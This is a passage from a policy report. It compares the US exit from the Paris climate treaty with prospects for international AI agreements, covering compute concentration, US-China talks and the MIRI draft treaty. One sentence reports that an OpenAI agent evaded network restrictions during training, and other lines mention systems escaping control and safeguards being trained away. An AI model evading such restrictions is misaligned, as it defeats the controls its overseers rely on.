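Without the United States and China, states producing about 89 percent of the remaining emissions would have had to ratify. The European Union or Russia could each have blocked the treaty alone, as Russia could have blocked Kyoto. Russia did not join Paris until October 2019. If all the other states had joined on the dates they actually did, the agreement would have taken effect about three years late at the earliest, and Russia would have had time to ask for concessions.

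The table measures emissions only for legal purposes. It uses the latest figures each state had reported, which were from 2005 for China and 2013 for the United States, and China's actual share in 2015 was considerably higher. Negotiators who expected both countries to refuse would probably have chosen a lower threshold. The treaty could then have taken effect without them, but it would still have left out close to two-fifths of world emissions.

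Withdrawal from a treaty already in force gives no other country this kind of leverage. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members did not have to win over Russia or any other country to keep it in force.

### Why self-set pledges made leaving less damaging

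Because Kyoto's caps were tradable, the American refusal changed the deal's value to the other members. Paris pledges depend on each other much less. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf argue that governments choose their pledges mainly for domestic reasons, such as cleaner air, energy security, public opinion and the hope of building new industries. None of these reasons disappears when the United States leaves. A 2017 commentary published by the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion and suggested that Trump's announcement had, if anything, strengthened support for the agreement.

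The same feature limits what the agreement can achieve. A government can pledge only the cuts it would have made anyway, or choose a very easy target. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India is likely to meet its target while its total emissions rise, because the target concerns emissions relative to the size of its economy.

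Paris also has no restrictions on trade with non-members like those in the Montreal Protocol. Kemp looked for tools members could use if the United States left, including a way for individual American states to take part, but the agreement does not let those states join. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods. The charge depends on the product's emissions and any carbon price already paid, so it doesn't specifically penalize countries outside Paris.

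### Two departures and one return

Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017. It took more than three years to complete, because a member cannot give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and the exit becomes final a year after notice. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election in which Trump lost the presidency. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day as president, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after an absence of 107 days.

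The second exit was quicker because the three-year wait was over. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month his government announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the government is still working to withdraw the country from UN climate efforts.

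Leaving the UN climate convention could matter more than leaving the Paris Agreement a second time. Only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, so a future president would have to bring the country back into both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count after a withdrawal. Rejoining might therefore require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which the Paris negotiators had worked to avoid.

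### The predictions of 2017 and 2018

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf thought that American emissions were unlikely to rise even without new federal policies, and that other countries would not weaken their pledges in response to the withdrawal. They worried most about funding for poorer countries.

In 2018, Jonathan Pickering and co-authors compared the exit with the American refusal of Kyoto. They expected the exit to do less harm, because momentum for climate action had grown since 1997, countries had other ways to work together, and the decision came after the treaty was in force. They were less optimistic about the design of Paris, because members set their own targets and face no penalty, so others might stay in the agreement and quietly do less. Curtin was more pessimistic, arguing in *The Paris Climate Agreement versus the Trump Effect* that the "Trump Effect" was already working against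 the momentum the agreement was supposed to create.

The optimists were right that other countries would stay in the agreement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favors climate action, noted at the time of the second US withdrawal that no other country had ever left, and none appears to have left since. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Javier Milei of Argentina both talked about leaving, but neither did.

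The record on pledges is mixed. In September and October 2020, weeks before the first US exit and before Biden was elected, China promised to reach carbon neutrality by 2060, and Japan and South Korea promised to do so by 2050. That December the European Union raised its target for 2030 from a 40 percent cut in emissions to 55 percent. These decisions fit the view that pledges come from domestic politics. But in the same month Brazil submitted a new pledge that allowed it to emit more than its old one did.

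The next round of plans, for 2035, went worse. Every G20 member except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States has submitted a plan with a target for that year, the Mail & Guardian reports, but only Mexico strengthened its target for 2030. China promised to cut emissions just 7 to 10 percent below their peak. Pickering's warning that members might stay and do less seems more plausible after this round than it did in 2020. It is hard to prove, though, because nobody knows what China would have offered if the American government had still wanted a deal.

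Another fear was that a hostile United States would obstruct the agreement from inside. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf cite Kemp on the risk that it might block the rulebook, the detailed rules for carrying out the agreement. The United States was still a member when governments finished most of the rulebook in Katowice in December 2018. It joined Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, but it did not block the rules.

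The forecasts paid less attention to pressure from outside the agreement. In October 2025 the United States threatened governments with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees if they supported a carbon charge on international shipping, and the UN's shipping agency put off the decision for a year. The charge was not part of the Paris Agreement, but it concerned emissions that Paris members wanted to cut. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) quotes the climate scientist Bill Hare as saying that American diplomacy is trying to make other countries pull back too.

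### Money for poorer countries

The prediction about finance took longer to come true. The United States had promised 3 billion dollars to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and had paid 1 billion by the time Trump first took office. When the fund asked for new money in 2019, the United States offered nothing. But Britain, Germany and France roughly doubled their earlier contributions, and the fund still raised nearly 10 billion dollars.

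In 2025 the United States canceled 4 billion dollars in unpaid pledges, and this time other donors seem less willing to replace the money. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, governments pledged about 50 million dollars to the Adaptation Fund, which helps countries prepare for the effects of warming. The fund's target for 2026 to 2029 is at least 1.2 billion dollars, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that 119 developing countries have requested about 2.8 billion dollars from a separate fund for climate damage.

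Urpelainen and Van de Graaf were right that money was the weakest point. But several European governments have also cut foreign aid since 2024, so the American withdrawal explains only part of the shortfall.

### How much warming the exit adds

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The October 2026 edition finds a 66 percent chance of limiting warming to 2.6°C by 2100 if members carry out all their pledges and keep up similar efforts. That warming estimate is about 0.1°C higher than the year before. ABC News reports that UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, says the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C by the end of the century.

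The projection got worse partly because UNEP changed how it counts the United States. While the country was a member, UNEP counted Biden's pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent from the 2005 level by 2035, although the Trump government clearly had no intention of meeting it. After the withdrawal, UNEP replaced the pledge with a projection based on current American policies. Its estimate of warming under all countries' current policies is 2.8°C, the same as the year before.

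The main damage comes from domestic policy. The government repealed most of Biden's climate subsidies and weakened rules on power plants, vehicles and methane. The United States is on course to emit almost 0.9 billion tons more in 2030 than under the earlier policies, according to UNEP figures in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). That is about 1.5 percent of current world emissions. But since Paris does not oblige members to meet their pledges, Trump could have made all these changes without leaving, as Urpelainen and Van de Graaf pointed out during his first term. Withdrawing probably added very little warming by itself, except through its influence on other governments.

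The 2017 paper's forecast for American emissions has only partly held up. Emissions were still lower in 2025 than in 2017, but they rose by 133 million tons that year, by far the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and power plants burned more coal. The paper treated the decline of coal as mostly an economic matter. The government has since ordered some coal plants to stay open longer than their owners planned, which suggests that politics can at least slow that decline.

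The 2025 UNEP report projected that lower emissions elsewhere would outweigh the American reversals in the coming years, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. So far, world emissions have stayed roughly flat. They were 58.4 billion tons in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is too small and uncertain to count as a fall. The difference came from land use, partly because wildfires released less.

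### How much the members could do alone

In the lowest-overshoot path in the UNEP report, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This path requires world emissions to fall 45 percent below the 2025 level by 2035. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent.

The United States produces roughly a tenth of world emissions. If its emissions stayed flat and no emitting industry moved there from other countries, the others would have to cut their emissions by 50 percent to cut the world total by 45 percent. Those five extra percentage points are a real burden, but a small one compared with the gap between 45 percent and what the members have promised. The United States is therefore not what this report calls a pivotal state for the 2035 goal. It becomes one later, because the world can hardly reach net zero while the United States keeps emitting at today's rate.

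The timing of the slowdown supports this. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts warming at 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. It finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. The United States was a member for almost all of those years, and its president supported the agreement for most of them.

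COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, failed mainly because of a quarrel among the remaining members. Negotiators ran almost 50 hours past the deadline without agreeing on an overall declaration. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Turkish officials, however, say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to language on trade. A separate decision on cutting emissions also failed, with Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed.

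Because these conferences decide by consensus, a few members can block a decision that the rest support. An American government that favored climate action might have helped to find a compromise, but the present one would more likely have made compromise harder, since staying in the Paris Agreement would have let it veto decisions.

The conference still kept the routine work going. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists decisions on carbon markets, on measuring how well countries prepare for climate impacts, and on moving the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Governments can evidently run the agreement without the United States, but they have not made their pledges add up to its goal, with or without US participation.

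### Paris and the price of solar panels

The outlook has improved since 2015, when UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that world emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. The agreement may not be responsible for all of this improvement.

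But much of the improvement was under way before Paris could have caused it. The cost of solar panels fell by more than 60 percent between 2009 and 2016, and energy-related CO2 emissions were nearly flat from 2014 through 2016. German subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar power cheaper, and both countries had reasons besides the agreement to continue. The later average also includes the pandemic, when emissions dropped sharply for a year.

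Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times faster. Government policy probably contributed to this growth, along with cheap technology. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that electricity policies cut emissions by 9 percent on average, compared with what would have happened without them. Carbon taxes and trading schemes cut emissions by 5 to 13 percent.

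These are effects of national laws, and some governments would have passed such laws without Paris. The agreement may have encouraged others by giving them a deadline for announcing a target and an audience for it. Researchers can't easily measure this with the kind of study they made of Kyoto, because almost every country joined Paris at about the same time, leaving few non-members to compare with the members.

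## How much of frontier AI sits in the United States, China and a few firms

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the remaining members still produced roughly nine-tenths of the world's emissions. The rest of the world has a far smaller share of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The United States accounts for more than half of compute, models and private investment, and together with China it accounts for more than four-fifths of each.

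### Compute, models and money

Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialized chips, whose computing capacity is called "compute". Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The group estimated these shares from customs records.

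Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Fifty came from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI also reports that private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies that year, including $285.9 billion into American firms and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones.

The table turns these figures into percentages and adds what would be left if one or both countries stayed out of an agreement.

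| Measure | United States | China | Left without the US | Left without China | Left without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72 | 10 | 28 | 90 | 18 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 53 | 32 | 47 | 68 | 16 |
| Private investment, 2025 | 83 | 4 | 17 | 96 | 13 |

The compute figures count chips by location, but the companies that control them may be based elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their data centers are abroad, so part of the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China belongs to firms that the American government can regulate.

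China's share is harder to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. In an older Epoch AI count of clusters, from May 2025, China had 15 percent. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought into China chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips. The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so if the customs figures missed every smuggled chip, China's share would rise by about four percentage points. Chinese firms also rent computing power in other countries, but no plausible correction brings China near the American level. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

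A count of models has the opposite fault, because it gives a small specialized model the same weight as a leading one. A model with authors in several countries also counts once for each country, so the percentages in the table are approximate. When Dror Poleg weighted the models in Epoch's database by training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The investment figures omit Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They also omit what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue, and American companies account for most of that spending.

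Capability looks much less lopsided, at least between the United States and China. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek had briefly drawn level a year earlier. A different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, showed a wider gap in September. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its new model, which it said was the highest score among models whose trained parameters anyone can download. These scores don't measure each country's share of frontier AI, and a lead of a few points may or may not matter for a particular danger.

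Developers elsewhere are further behind. Mistral, a French company and the best-known European developer, trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia chips and released it in December 2025. By Mistral's own account, it ranked sixth among downloadable models on LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Newer models have come out since, but that position, behind several Chinese models, was typical of the best work outside the two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

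### When one developer is enough

A state's share of frontier AI is a good guide to how much its absence from an agreement matters when harm accumulates from many sources, as it does with greenhouse gases. The share can mislead badly if a single developer could cause a worldwide disaster, for example by losing control of a system that then spreads, or by releasing one that helps someone make a biological weapon. The absent state's share of all models would then matter less than the chance that one of its models causes such a disaster.

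An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that over some period each of two leading states carries a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, that each of twenty other states carries a 0.1 percent chance, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is one minus the probability that everyone avoids it:

1 − (0.9)² × (0.999)²⁰ ≈ 20.6 percent.

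If the twenty smaller states sign a treaty that removes their risk entirely, the total falls to 19 percent. If only one leader removes its risk, the total falls to about 11.8 percent. If only the two leaders do, it falls to about 2 percent.

A treaty joined by 20 of the 22 states therefore achieves very little here, and even one that includes every state except one leader leaves a 10 percent risk. This resembles eradicating a disease, except that the countries differ enormously in how likely they are to fail.

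The example also treats each state's risk as fixed. A leader whose rival has stopped might slow down, since it has less reason to hurry. Or it might attract the rival's engineers and customers and become more dangerous, which would be a form of leakage. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

A government can reduce harms from local uses of AI whatever other governments do. If employers in a country use hiring software that discriminates against older applicants, most of the damage falls on people in that country. The model may come from California or Hangzhou, but the government can still regulate the employer. A group of states without the United States and China could do a good deal to reduce such harms, just as Croatia benefited from clearing its own minefields.

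### How fast capability spreads

The example's conclusion depends on the smaller states' risk being tiny. If each of the twenty carried a 1 percent risk, the total would be 33.7 percent. Removing the leaders' risk would lower the total to 18.2 percent, and removing the smaller states' risk would lower it to 19 percent, so the two groups would matter almost equally.

Something like this could happen because capability spreads. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and change it, including by training away its safeguards. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The lag may have grown since then, judging by the September 2026 scores, though scores don't convert neatly into months. If a danger begins at a certain level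 of capability, the lag is roughly the time between the first company reaching that level and many people having access to it.

Publishing a model also cannot be undone. A government that joins an agreement after its companies have released a model can stop them from releasing the next one, but copies of the first will remain on computers in other countries. The conduct of states that build no models then starts to matter, because people who use and modify the released model live there.

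Many states could also train a moderately capable model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation by a computer. A thousand H100 chips could do that much computation in about twelve days, running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which such training can use. If 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, it amounts to about three million H100-equivalents, though American firms control some of it. The largest recent models probably took hundreds of times as much computation as the proposed limit. But better methods and data keep raising what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computation, so a country far behind the frontier may soon be able to build a model as capable as today's best.

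This evidence weakens but doesn't reverse the case for ignoring everyone except the two leaders. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, so China's government could slow the spread by forbidding publication. And a country that can run a copied model can't necessarily train its successor. The lag helps the leaders more with dangers that only the newest systems pose than with dangers that arise at a known level of capability.

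Chip production is a second exception to the dominance of the United States and China. American firms design most leading AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them, as Stanford HAI notes. According to the supply-chain study *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply more than 90 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals, and two South Korean firms supply about 88 percent of the fast memory. The Netherlands has built no leading model, but it is arguably pivotal to any agreement on chips, which is why some proposals would have such countries use their position to apply pressure.

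China depends on this chain more than the United States does. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

### Treaties are slow

The number of states that matter also depends on how long an agreement takes. The landmine ban was quick for a large treaty, but took 29 months from Axworthy's invitation in October 1996 to its entry into force. The Rome Statute took four years from adoption to entry into force, and the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven. The Paris Agreement took less than a year, after four years of formal negotiation.

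The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate it would grow about eighteen-fold during a process as short as the landmine ban's, and almost 120-fold in four years. The length of task that AI systems can complete has also grown quickly. The research group METR put its doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months. Growth may slow, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. But a treaty limit set at the start of talks would probably be badly out of date by the end, with many more states able to reach it.

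A few states can reach an agreement faster than many. In July 1963, after years of failed attempts at a wider ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks of final talks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty was in force by October. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was still useful because the two superpowers had carried out most of the tests.

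### The firms

AI development is even more concentrated by company than by country. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A few company boards could therefore change the pace of the whole field without a treaty.

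In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

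On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

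The value of such promises depends on what a company loses by keeping them. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). A company that stops alone may fall behind, which is the problem states face in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet firms sometimes pause even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In September OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most capable models after one of its agents evaded network restrictions during training. The pause did not depend on rivals doing the same, but it followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, so it is weak evidence that the company would stop because of a more general risk.

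Accepting an outside evaluator burdens a company much less than pausing development does, and competitors gain little if only one company accepts. Companies are therefore more likely to keep promises about evaluation than promises about pace. Lasting limits on pace would probably require governments to bind all the leading firms at once, as the European Union is trying to do with some narrower duties on developers that sell there.

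Governments can still overrule the firms if they choose to. In November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban would further raise the American share of compute and leave other states with even less under their own jurisdiction.

### What two signatures could cover

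The United States and China together hold about 82 percent of AI compute, which is why an agreement without them is so weak and why one between them would be unusually strong. By comparison, even a perfect climate agreement between the two in 2012 would have left more than half of the world's fossil-fuel emissions untouched.

The most detailed proposal for such a bargain is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would stop development until researchers know how to make such systems safe, which could take decades.

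An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others later. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover new models well below the current frontier, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

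To check compliance, governments would first find existing large stocks of AI chips through sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and inspections, and move them into monitored facilities. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies make them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The draft also bans some research, since better algorithms would let a developer achieve more with less computation. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban, which looks much harder to verify because people can develop ideas without a data center.

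Scher and colleagues think an agreement would need more members than the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would also fail in time without worldwide enforcement. They expect the two powers to offer nearly every other country security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and to use sanctions if that fails. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project in a country that refused to stop it. Under this plan, the great powers would found the treaty and smaller states might refuse to join, which is the reverse of the usual problem with such treaties.

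This is more plausible than a treaty that starts with the smaller states, because the two leaders can offer and threaten far more. But it also asks for far more than any arms control treaty has. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, that the agreement would give up the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. The sacrifice would also be unequal, since the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Governments that think the risk of extinction is remote would see little reason to accept these terms. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. That share is worrying, but most of these respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

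The United States and China could make a more modest deal without accepting MIRI's premises. They could agree to test models for a few dangerous abilities before release, or to keep the most dangerous models from being published. The concentration of frontier AI helps with these aims too, if the two governments are willing to talk.

### The US-China talks after Shenzhen

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI with each other. Their officials did so during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz,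 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said their planned dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and that both countries would go on competing.

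Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, or how one side would know that the other was complying.

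The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He had resisted new guardrails in September, and at the Shenzhen summit he had promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The two positions may be compatible if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a deal between two. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a timetable for them, KJZZ reports.

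Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The chip dispute is a serious obstacle to a bargain like MIRI's, because the United States would have to stop using its lead in compute against China and start limiting its own compute.

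A warning channel is still worth having. Each government benefits from hearing quickly about an escaped system or a cyberattack by an AI agent, even if they never agree on anything else, and neither has to slow its own companies to take part. A limit on training or release would be much harder to settle. It would also face political obstacles in the United States, where the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. One analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said this left Trump less room to deliver on his promises. The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty, and a later president could leave an agreement made without Senate approval, as Trump left the Paris Agreement.

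## AI agreements made without the United States, China or both

The United States and China used to accept the same general statements about AI. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March and a Chinese one in July, and no country asked for a vote on either. Governments have kept making agreements since then, but one or both powers have stayed out of most of them. Few of these agreements oblige members to do much, so a government that refuses to join is often objecting to the idea of international rules more than to what the agreement would require of it.

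### Without the United States

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to report every year on what existing research shows about AI's risks and benefits. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China neither voted against the appointments nor abstained, and it asked the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own capacity.

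The panel places no duties on any state. It reviews published research, so the United States cannot stop its work by refusing to support it, just as American absence did not stop the League of Nations' reports on epidemics. But the panel cannot make companies hand over information, and companies publish only part of what they know about their newest models.

A year earlier, in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, had signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. The statement set out broad aims, such as wider access to AI and less concentration in the market, and was not binding. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, wanted more from the text, which its government said lacked practical clarity on global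 governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it first proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, became founding members in the summer of 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Indonesia has joined too, and Singapore says it is considering membership. China says the organization is open to everyone. Kazakhstan hopes membership will give it a voice in setting regional and global standards. Business Standard mentions no duty to limit what members' companies build. If there is none, the American absence reduces the organization's influence over standards but does not prevent any restraint that members had agreed on.

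### Without China

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only agreement in this section that would give its members detailed legal duties on how they control AI. Members must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium.

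The duties are much looser for private companies. Each member can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them directly or to address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States had reportedly pressed for this kind of flexibility. The convention also excludes national defense, lets members exempt activities that protect national security, and exempts most research and development. It would therefore have little effect on a company training a frontier model until the model was in use.

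The United States, under Joe Biden, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature, as did Britain, Israel, Norway and the European Union. China took no part in the negotiations. More than a dozen governments signed in the first year, but none had ratified by September 2025, so the convention was not yet in force. It needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, so no single state can block it. American ratification is unlikely, given the present government's hostility to international AI rules, so in practice the convention is closer to an agreement without either power.

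The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials, and to protect sensitive technologies. Fourteen countries had joined by 6 May 2026, when Norway signed, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). They included Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC have their headquarters, were not on the ministry's list.

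Norway's trade minister explained the decision mainly in terms of market access for Norwegian companies. As the ministry describes it, the initiative concerns supply chains and doesn't limit the models that members may build. China's absence doesn't weaken the initiative, because one of its purposes is to reduce members' dependence on China. It is therefore a poor precedent for a safety agreement, although a group that coordinated chip supplies might one day be able to enforce such an agreement.

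### The military summits as a test

Summits on military AI come closest to showing whether the absence of the United States discourages other countries, because similar groups of governments have met three times. The Netherlands hosted the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit in The Hague in 2023, South Korea hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary text for countries to endorse.

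| Summit | United States | China | Countries endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 |

Reuters reported that China had endorsed the 2023 text, although a later Reuters summary in Asia Financial treats China as having endorsed neither of the first two texts. If the earlier report is right, support did not fall when China dropped out, but it fell by some 25 countries when the United States did. Attendance doesn't explain the fall, because roughly two-thirds of the countries present in Seoul endorsed the text, compared with 35 of 85 in A Coruña.

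The American absence probably accounts for part of this. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn similarly suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments find it hard to commit to principles that a great power might later oppose. But the text had also changed, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Three summits are too few to separate the two explanations. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine all signed, so several of the countries that depend most on American military support did not follow the United States.

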